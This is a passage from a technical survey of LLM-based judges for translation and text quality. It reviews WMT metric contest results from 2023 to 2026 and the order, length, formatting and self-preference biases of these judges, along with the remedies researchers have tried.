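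The measure may be part of the trouble, because counting characters gives one long error more weight than several short ones. For the 2026 task, WMT switched to pairing each error a model marks with at most one human mark and measuring how well each pair overlaps. A minor error now has a quarter of the weight of a major one, whatever its length.

### Do the errors explain the score?

AutoMQM and GEMBA-MQM calculate a translation's score from the errors the model marks, so the errors explain the score in a narrow sense. But the model may first judge the translation to be poor and then mark enough errors to match. GEMBA-MQM's discarded category hints at this. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt that produced many misused labels ranked the 2022 systems better than the cleaned-up prompt did. That would be odd if a good ranking depended on getting the individual errors right, though Kocmi and Federmann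 suspect the result is a quirk of that test set.

The connection between the marked errors and the score is looser when the model chooses the score itself. In tests by Guttmann and colleagues, Qwen3-VL's error marks rarely matched the human ones, but its overall scores had an average soft pairwise accuracy of 0.83 for ranking systems, compared with 0.71 between the two human annotators. Its scores probably depend on more than the errors it lists. One could test this directly by deleting a listed error, or changing its severity, before the model gives its score, and checking whether the score changes. Guttmann and colleagues leave the effect of the listed errors on the score to future research.

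It is easier to test whether a listed error is real. Guttmann and colleagues describe a method called MQM-APE, in which a model corrects the errors and then compares the translations before and after. The method drops any error whose correction doesn't improve the translation. Guttmann and colleagues tried a check that takes less computation, dropping errors that the model had listed but not fixed in its own corrected version. It helped very little, which they attribute to the small models' weak editing.

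## LLM judges in the yearly translation contests, 2023 to 2026

Most tests of translation judges in 2023 used data whose human ratings were already public. Researchers can then keep the prompt that happens to fit the ratings best, and the data may have been in the language model's training set. The yearly WMT contests largely avoid both problems because metrics have to score new translations before their developers can see the ratings.

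### How the contests work

Each year, WMT collects new source texts, and the entrants in its translation contest translate them. Metric developers receive the translations, usually with references, and send back a score for every segment. In 2026 they had ten days to do this, from 23 July to 2 August (WMT, 2026). Raters judge the same translations, and the organisers calculate how well each metric agrees with them. A language model may have been trained on some of the source texts if they were online, but it can't have been trained on the ratings because they didn't exist yet.

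The organisers also run some metrics themselves. Most are familiar baselines such as BLEU and COMET-22, but a few are control programs that lack information any sensible metric would need, including one that is not given the translation. If a control does well, the test is probably too easy or rewards something other than quality.

### 2023 and 2024: learned metrics stay ahead

The findings of the 2023 contest are subtitled "Metrics Might Be Guilty, References Are Not Innocent", because some of the human references were poor enough to distort the scores of metrics that relied on them. The learned metric xCOMET came first overall. GEMBA-MQM, which used GPT-4, finished in the next group with that year's MetricX. GEMBA-MQM ranked systems more accurately than any other entry, but it was weaker at scoring single segments, which lowered its overall placing.

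The 2024 contest report was subtitled "Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?" Language models now produced many of the translations, while the learned metrics had trained mostly on the output of older systems. The learned metrics MetricX-24 and xCOMET still ranked in the top group, and GEMBA-ESA, again using GPT-4, was just behind. But each of these contests was a narrow test, with expert ratings for only three language pairs.

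### The upset of 2025

Lavie and colleagues made the 2025 contest much broader and harder. It covered 16 language pairs, from Czech-German to English-Maasai. The segments were long, often whole paragraphs, and a program picked source texts likely to be difficult to translate. The organisers also had 12 general language models score every translation, using one plain prompt with no examples and no reference translation.

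These are the average results for the 14 language pairs that had references, with soft pairwise accuracy for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for segments:

| Metric | How it works | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER-No-Ref | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.499 |
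| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | matches embeddings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | overlap of characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | overlap of words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | learned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | learned, reference-free | 0.526 | 0.484 |

LLM judges took the top places for ranking translation systems, with GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref statistically tied for first. For scoring single segments, the top three metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore. YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore but gives rare words more weight. MetricX-25, which Juraska and colleagues built from Gemma 3 and trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023, ranked below YiSi-1 and chrF on both tasks. This reversed the 2022 results, in which learned metrics clearly beat the older ones.

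Model quality still mattered a lot. With the same prompt as GPT-4.1, Mistral 7B reached only 0.527 for systems, barely above the 0.509 of the control that never sees the translation. But an open model could do well with more elaborate prompting. One entry had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 score seven aspects of a translation before giving an overall score. It reached 0.760 for systems, higher than MetricX-25, but its 0.467 for segments was lower than MetricX-25's.

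### Good at ranking systems, poor at single translations

GPT-4.1 is the best metric for systems but worse than BLEU for segments. Tied scores are probably a large part of the reason, as they were for GEMBA on the 2022 data.

Tie-calibrated accuracy counts a metric's tie as correct only if the human raters also tied the pair. In 2025, the control that is not given the translation scored every translation of a passage the same, so it tied every pair. Its segment-level accuracy was 0.193, which means the raters tied only about 19% of the pairs, compared with 53% in the 2022 English-German data.

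Suppose an overlap metric and a judge each compare 100 pairs, 19 of which people have tied. The overlap metric never produces a tie, and the judge ties 30 pairs at random:

| | Overlap metric | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ties that people also gave | 0 | 6 |
| Pairs that both the metric and people put in an order | 81 | 57 |
| Of these, pairs in the right order | 56 (69%) | 43 (75%) |
| Total correct | 56 | 49 |

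When the judge picks a winner, it is right more often, but its total is lower. These numbers are invented, though the totals are close to the real results for chrF and GPT-4.1.

Claude 4's result is stronger evidence that ties are the problem. A program that gave every translation a random decimal score would order about half of the untied pairs correctly and reach an accuracy of 0.40. Claude 4 reached only 0.352, but it ranked systems far too well to have been guessing, so it must have left many pairs tied. This suggests that finer scores could fix part of the problem. The low score is still fair, because a tie doesn't help someone choose between two translations.

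GEMBA-v2 has GPT-4.1 mini mark errors in each translation ten times and combines the ten scores into one, which makes exact ties much less common. Its segment accuracy was 0.044 higher than the larger GPT-4.1's, but its system accuracy was 0.038 lower. Marking errors may also have raised segment accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining scores.

Another possible remedy is to have the model judge translations relative to each other. Yan and Ding (2025), in *Nvidia-Nemo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission*, found that this improved the agreement of Qwen3's scores with human ratings, but only if the model refined its initial evaluation in a second stage. The contest results don't confirm the improvement, since their relative version scored nearly the same as their other Qwen3 entry for systems (0.737 compared with 0.736) and slightly lower for segments (0.391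 compared with 0.399).

A judge can also be better at scoring single translated segments than at ranking systems. *TQLite* (2026), a paper on training small models to judge translations, ran GEMBA-MQM's prompt with several newer models on the 2022 data. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well on segments, beating GPT-4 for Chinese to English, but lagged behind other models at ranking systems. This could happen if a model judges most segments sensibly but slightly favours the style of certain systems.

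### Why the older metrics did so well

Lavie and colleagues investigated why simple metrics had beaten the learned ones. They ruled out the choice of system-level measure, because replacing soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy only lowered chrF's score from 0.789 to 0.783 and left GPT-4.1's at 0.849.

Their best evidence concerns translation systems that developers had tuned to automatic metrics such as COMET, which may then overrate them. The organisers repeated the system-level calculation with only those systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned in this way, mainly general language models and public translation services:

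| Metric | All systems | Selected systems only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |

COMET-22's deficit to chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so tuning could explain most of it. Its deficit to GPT-4.1 only halved, from 0.140 to 0.070. The selection rule is a guess about how each system was built, and removing systems also changes the mix of good and bad translations. But the scores of chrF and the best LLM judges hardly changed, so the smaller set is unlikely to have been simply easier to rank. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned of the same problem, since its automatic scores could favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them.

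Lavie and colleagues ran this test only on system rankings, so it can't explain the segment results. In those results, COMET-22 was behind chrF by a small gap of 0.015, though it used to be far ahead.

The organisers also mention the difficult texts, longer segments, smaller number of segments and wider range of languages, but they didn't test these separately. Length alone doesn't look like a good explanation. One team split the long segments into sentences, scored each sentence with a version of MetricX and averaged the scores. This method reached 0.654 for systems and 0.509 for segments, below the ordinary reference-free version of MetricX-25, at 0.681 and 0.524. The range of languages is a more plausible explanation, since learned metrics had few or no ratings to train on for Bhojpuri or Maasai. Lavie and colleagues note that scores for low-resource languages also vary more, which could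 affect how a metric ranks translations, whereas scoring them all equally too low would not.

The choice of passages may also have helped chrF. To save the raters' time, the organisers collected ratings only for the half of the passages that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. If larger differences in wording tend to come with larger differences in quality, this selection would favour overlap metrics. Recalculating the results on a random sample of passages would settle the question, but it would need new ratings.

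### What a reference adds

The paper's subtitle ends "References Still Help". TASER seems to offer a good test of that claim, because both versions use OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and only one gets the reference. That version's accuracy was 0.013 higher for systems and 0.050 higher for segments.

However, TASER-Ref also did better on English-Italian and English-Maasai, for which no references were available to the entrants:

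| | Systems, with references available | Segments, with references available | Systems, no references | Segments, no references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.738 | 0.528 |
| TASER-No-Ref | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.710 | 0.493 |
| Difference | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.035 |

Something other than the reference, such as the prompt, must have differed between the versions. If that accounts for 0.035 of the segment-level difference everywhere, the reference added only about 0.015, and it added nothing to the ranking of systems. Two language pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but 0.050 is almost certainly too high.

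MetricX-25 had versions with and without the reference. Using the reference raised its system-level accuracy from 0.681 to 0.727 and its segment-level accuracy from 0.524 to 0.539. A learned metric still gained noticeably from references in 2025, while a strong reasoning model may have needed them much less.

A poor reference translation can make metrics that rely on it less accurate. In five language pairs, the raters put the human reference alone in the top group. In English-Russian, English-Chinese and Czech-German, they ranked it around the middle. Average system-level accuracy was lower in these three pairs than in the other five, by 0.163 for YiSi-1 and 0.152 for chrF, but by only 0.030 for GPT-4.1, which didn't see the references. An older metric that leads a contest on average could therefore be a poor choice for a company whose references are badly translated.

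### How many points make a difference

The 2025 data also gives developers a rough guide to reading scores. Lavie and colleagues calculated how far apart two systems' scores must be for an 80% chance that raters would also find a statistically significant difference. They compared this with the gap at which the metric's own scores usually differ significantly:

| Metric | Gap for 80% confidence in a human difference | Gap for 80% confidence in a difference in the metric's own scores |
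|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| TASER-Ref | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |

If GPT-4.1 gives one system an average of 84 and another 82, it would probably rank the two in the same order on another sample of texts. But a gap of 6.1 points is needed to be confident that people would notice the difference. A significance test on the judge's scores measures only how consistent the judge is, not whether it is right. Scales also differ between judges, so a three-point gap means more from GEMBA-v2 than from GPT-4.1. These thresholds are averages over very different languages, and the organisers stress that they don't replace significance tests or human evaluation.

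### 2026: judges lead at both levels

For segments, the 2026 contest used Pairwise Difference Pearson, a measure by DiIanni and Deutsch that penalizes a tie only slightly if people see little difference between the translations. If ties were a large part of the problem in 2025, LLM judges should do better under this measure.

They did. The findings of the contest, presented in Budapest on 28 and 29 October, include a table for the eight language pairs that WMT had asked entrants to put first if they couldn't cover all 21. *Hy-MT3* reproduces ten of its rows:

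| Metric | Uses a reference | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| bytepop_pro10, an ensemble | yes | 0.918 | 0.733 |
| chrF | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU, a version of BLEU | yes | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| gemba-poly, with Llama 3.3 | no | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |
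| xCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi | no | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The best judges were well ahead on single segments and needed no references. The change of measure probably isn't the only reason for their lead, since these models were also much newer than GPT-4.1 and the languages were different. The segment figures can't be compared with those of 2025.

As in 2025, chrF did well at the system level, finishing only 0.034 behind the leader and again ahead of COMET-22. But professionals had translated the references for earlier contests from scratch, while most of the 2026 references were machine translations that people had corrected, or texts that a program had generated or selected. A corrected machine translation keeps much of the machine's wording, so chrF may favour systems that translate in a similar way.

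*Hy-MT3* concludes that all the LLM judges clearly beat the conventional metrics, but in the table the judge based on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, was behind chrF at both levels. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, which lists the conference programme, gives the findings' subtitle as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". None of the table's ten rows is for a compact open model, so the table doesn't show how close such models came. WMT had planned to run Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 as baselines, so they are likely candidates. The subtitle's claim also fits the work of Guttmann and colleagues, in which open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked the 2025 systems well.

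More elaborate prompting added very little to a strong model. Hy-MT3's developers tested their own judge, TransRubric, on the same data. It also ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it checks each translation against a list of possible faults before scoring it. The segment-level result rose from 0.736 to 0.744, and the system-level result fell from 0.924 to 0.920. They ran this test after the contest, when they could already have seen the ratings, so even the small gain may be overstated.

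A separate test by the same team suggests that single translations are hard to compare and that one annotator's choice is a weak guide to quality. Ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. Experts then revised the scores, and the average of the revised scores was the gold standard. On average, an annotator's choice between two translations matched the gold standard in 54.7% of pairs. TransRubric, running on two open models, matched it in 59.9%, more often than seven of the ten annotators, even though the gold standard was built from the annotators' own scores.

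*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a reference-free LLM judge that ranked machine translations corrected by people first or second in every language pair that included them. Human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The corrected translations may have been better, or the judge may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source and lower scores to those that rephrase freely. Kim and colleagues didn't have the human ratings when they wrote the paper, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

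Developers may also be starting to tune their translation systems to LLM judges. In 2025, very few had done this for GPT-4.1. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates several translations of each segment, has language models compare them in pairs and submits the winner. If the judges that choose the translation resemble the judges that later score it, the scores may become inflated, as happened to COMET. The conflict is worse than it was with learned metrics if one company's model both chooses and scores the translation.

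### Languages with little training text

The broad 2025 contest provides some of the best evidence on low-resource languages, those with little text for training. Many systems made a basic mistake in these languages. They wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could spot the translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they used the cut-off that gave the highest $F_1$, the measure that combines precision and recall:

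| Rater or metric | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98% | 78% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 49% |
| TASER-Ref | 77% | 50% | 56% | 53% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76% | 25% | 29% | 47% |
| MetricX-25 | 77% | 37% | 49% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% | 41% |
| Control that never sees the translation | 76% | 18% | 8% | 26% |

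About six in ten Arabic translations failed, so calling every translation a failure would score roughly 76%. Claude 4 and GEMBA-v2 did almost no better than that, although the second human rater was nearly perfect. In Serbian, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 came much closer to the second human rater and scored far above the learned metrics. In Icelandic, where failures had less to do with the wrong language or script, several judges agreed with the first rater more closely than the second rater did.

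GEMBA-v2 ranked second among the LLM judges at the segment level, so its 29% for Serbian shows the risk of choosing a judge by its average. A company could catch many of these failures more cheaply with a program that checks the language and script before any judge grades the translation.

Small models have more trouble judging translations in less common languages. The five language pairs with the best references included translation into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic, while the three with weak references involved Russian, Chinese and German. Command R7B's system-level accuracy was 0.201 higher on the second set, and that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 0.199 higher. Neither model was given the references, so reference quality can't have affected the scores. The models probably handle Russian and German better than Estonian and Icelandic. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on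 the first set.

The *Hy-MT3* paper scored translations with both TransRubric and GEMBA, running on different models. Both judges placed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in its reasoning mode, slightly ahead of Hy-MT3 for translation between Chinese and 32 widely used languages. For translation between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, TransRubric put DeepSeek ahead, 92.2 to 83.9, but GEMBA put Hy-MT3 ahead, 70.2 to 67.9. One of TransRubric's two models is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself, which may have favoured its own translations. The paper reported no human ratings for these languages, so it isn't clear which judge was right.

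The 2026 contest added languages such as Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian, for which entrants had no earlier WMT ratings to develop their judges on. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, made artificial Northern Sámi data to help them choose a model and a prompt, and acknowledged that they were extrapolating. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested GEMBA more carefully, on English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It compared GEMBA with LLM judges' labels for 3,000 translations, and also with 500 labels by its author, in case GEMBA was only predicting what other models would say.

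Many projects never compare their LLM judge with human raters. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of how researchers use LLM judges across languages, lists several such papers. It also reports that judges are generally less effective than human annotators, particularly at understanding cultural common sense and interpreting fluency. Developers most need an automatic judge in languages where qualified raters are hard to find, but those are also the languages where they have the least evidence that it works.

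## Biases and instability of LLM judges, and the remedies tried

### GPT-4's preference for GPT-3.5's summaries

An LLM judge can agree well with people on average and still favour some texts for reasons unrelated to their quality. Liu and colleagues looked for one such bias in the paper that introduced G-Eval. They had GPT-4 score pairs of news summaries that human annotators had already compared. In each pair, a freelance writer had written one summary and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) the other.

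On average, GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher than human-written ones, even in the pairs where people had preferred the human summary. The gaps were small, since the chart of average scores runs only from 3.75 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. GPT-4 also agreed with the annotators to some extent, as it scored human summaries higher when people had preferred them than when they had not.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, good summaries are hard to compare. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Second, a model may apply the same criteria when it writes summaries and when it judges them.

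The low agreement could explain why GPT-4's preference appeared in every group, but not why GPT-4 had it. If the annotators had chosen almost at random, sorting the pairs by their choices would hardly have separated good summaries from bad ones, so any general preference of GPT-4's would have appeared in every group. GPT-4 may have preferred GPT-3.5's summaries simply because they were better. Later in 2023, Pu, Gao and Wan found in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* that people clearly preferred summaries by language models to human-written ones.

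### The order of the answers

The next fault was easier to prove, because the order in which a judge sees two answers can't change which one is better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare answers to the 80 questions that Vicuna's developers had used. Each judge saw every pair in both orders:

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Verdicts that changed with the order |
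|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on either 66 questions or 2, depending only on the order of the two answers, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to ignore it. GPT-4 favoured the first answer and ChatGPT the second. The effect was much smaller when one assistant was clearly better.

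Wang and colleagues tested several remedies by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with the majority opinion of three human annotators. The two agreed on 52.7% of questions with the original prompt, and on 58.7% when GPT-4 wrote an explanation before scoring and the scores from three replies were averaged. Using three replies for each order of the answers raised agreement to 62.5%. Six replies without balancing the order reached 60.9%, so balancing added 1.6 percentage points, or about one question in 80.

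They also sent the 16 questions with the most inconsistent verdicts to people, which raised agreement to 73.8%, above the average annotator's 71.7%. But the human majority was also the answer key, so those 16 questions were automatically right. Sending 16 random questions would have given about 70%.

Newer models have less order bias when they judge chat answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. A judge without order bias would choose the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, and the small open model Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away.

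These averages can hide biases that cancel out. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first on ten pairs and whichever comes second on another ten, its average bias is zero, but its verdicts on all 20 pairs depend on the order. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how many verdicts changed when the order was swapped. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder test.

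Progress on summaries is much less clear. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 reversed its choice between two summaries in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and a small Llama 2 model in 89%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) still found reversal rates between 24% and 53% with four newer judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The summaries in the 2026 study were similar in length and quality, which makes the test harder.

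In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came after them, it picked the first for 7% and the second for 26%.

A judge's record on one task is a poor guide to its record on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in the MT-Bench test by Norman and colleagues. But in 908 comparisons on SummEval, its verdict depended on the order of the summaries, according to *BayesJudge* (2026), and in 794 of these it chose the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons.

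Letting the model reason before it answers may help more than any change to the prompt. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that order effects almost disappear in reasoning models, though its tests used multiple-choice questions and collections of documents, not judging tasks. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off to make the models comparable, so their figures may overstate the bias of judges that reason.

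Zarei and colleagues tried a remedy for judges that must choose between close summaries. The judge first analyses both summaries on each criterion, then chooses one or calls them equal. Compared with judging each criterion without the analysis or the option of a tie, this cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. Much of the improvement came from ties, however. The judges called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. Without human ratings, it isn't clear how many of these ties were right. Allowing ties without the analysis sometimes made the verdicts less consistent.

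Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested remedies against human choices on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The most effective remedy judged each pair of answers in both orders and added a scoring guide and written reasoning. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to be statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement of any judge, 71.0%, at roughly a fifteenth of Claude's cost, so a cheap judge with a careful procedure can be a better choice than an expensive one with a simple prompt.

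### Long answers and formatting

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer longer answers, using 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-4 failed much less often than GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.

Length bias is harder to isolate in ordinary answers, because a longer answer often contains more useful information. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, notes that human raters also tended to prefer longer answers on MT-Bench. A preference for longer answers is therefore a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what their quality justifies.

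*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction for AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares each assistant's answers with those of a fixed baseline. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the assistant, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b + c)}}$$

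where $a$ stands for the assistant, $b$ for the instruction and $c$ for the length difference. The corrected win rate comes from setting $c$ to zero. Suppose $a$ is 0.2, $b$ is 0 and the assistant's long answers add 0.6. The predicted win rate is 69% before the correction and 55% after it. The correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. It may also remove credit that a longer answer deserves, since the regression sees only its length.

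Recent measurements disagree about how much of the bias is left. Soumik had judges compare answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that deserved a tie, and also compared plain text with the same content in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and lists. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it preferred the other:

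| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

There were only 50 length pairs, so Claude's −0.12 means it preferred the shorter version just six more times than the longer one. The preference for Markdown is much clearer. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time on the same pairs. Developers can avoid this problem by removing the formatting before the judge sees the answers, unless they also want to assess formatting.

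Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most 0.0103, even for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. This is hard to believe because people tend to prefer the longer answers on MT-Bench, so a judge that agrees with people should have a clearly positive correlation even if it has no length bias. The calculation may therefore not measure what it is supposed to.

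Zarei and colleagues reduced the preference for longer summaries by controlling length before judging. A program counted the words in each summary and sent it back to the model until it was close to 10% of the article's length. Before this correction, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, with an average gap of 13 to 14 words between winner and loser. Afterward, it won 57%, with an average gap of about one word. One extra word can hardly sway a judge, so the remaining preference probably has another cause, such as better models using slightly more of the allowed length.

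Some models trained specifically to score answers now favour concise answers instead. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter AllenAI model tested on maths problems picked the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, showed the opposite bias, picking the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Newer models can therefore still have a length bias, and a correction that always penalizes long answers could make some judges worse.

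### A preference for the model's own text

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested likelihood scores such as BARTScore and GPTScore on summaries of 1,000 news articles. The scores tended to be higher when the same model had written the summary and computed the score, particularly without a reference. This almost follows from the definition of a likelihood score, because a model generates text to which it assigns high probability.

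Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 state preferences between their own summaries and those written by each other or by humans, without telling them who had written which. Each model favoured its own. The researchers had no human ratings of these pairs, but they could compare the judges with each other. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average preference of 0.60 over GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.55 over GPT-4's. If both judges measured the same quality accurately, the two numbers would add up to 1. They add up to 1.15, so at least one judge must be favouring its own text. In the experiment, every pair of judges had a total above 1.

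GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Further training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because a model could favour text that resembles its own whether or not it can identify the author.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found some support for this second possibility. They used a GPT-3 model to measure the perplexity of SummEval summaries; lower perplexity means more predictable text. Summaries that GPT-4 gave a 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 6.36 for those that experts gave a 5. At a score of 2, the averages were 8.15 for GPT-4 and 6.80 for the experts. GPT-4 therefore rewarded predictable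 text more than the experts did, even though other models had written the summaries.

Two papers try to separate real bias from other causes of measured self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent judgement of each answer's quality, so that a strong model doesn't look biased just because its answers are good. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a second control, because a model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer when judging. It will then often choose a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

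One control for self-preference bias replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and compares the votes. On open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average vote probability of 39.1%, compared with about 32% for other models' inferior answers. This leaves 6.8 percentage points attributable to self-preference. Across the repeated experiments, the control explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias.

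Some bias remained in the Qwen 2.5 family. On AlpacaEval, it was around zero for the smallest models, 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter version and 11.9 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Larger models may have a more distinctive style, or may recognise it better. The quality labels came from a vote of three other models, so part of the effect could also arise because those models and Qwen judge quality differently.

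Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. Labelling work of equal quality as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had produced it. The task involved making selections instead of writing text, which removed differences in style that might give away the author. Hiding the authors' names is an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove stylistic clues to who wrote a text.

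Early studies exaggerated self-preference, which varies too much across judges to correct with a single number. On Arena-Hard, *UDA* (2025) measured it at −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own answers. Little controlled evidence exists yet on the newest models, so it isn't clear whether the real effect has shrunk.

### Wording, scale and model version

LLM-Eval had a model score several criteria in one reply, so earlier scores could influence later ones. Stureborg and colleagues found a strong influence in GPT-4. When it scored coherence and consistency together, the two scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo's coherence scores had a Kendall correlation with expert ratings of 0.400 when coherence came first and 0.368 when it came last. Scoring one criterion per request avoids this influence but costs more.

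The scoring scale mattered more. GPT-4's average Kendall correlation with the experts was 0.339 on a 1–5 scale, 0.428 on 1–10 and 0.383 on 1–100. On the 1–100 scale, the models rarely gave scores below 60 and gave 90 and 95 far more often than 92.

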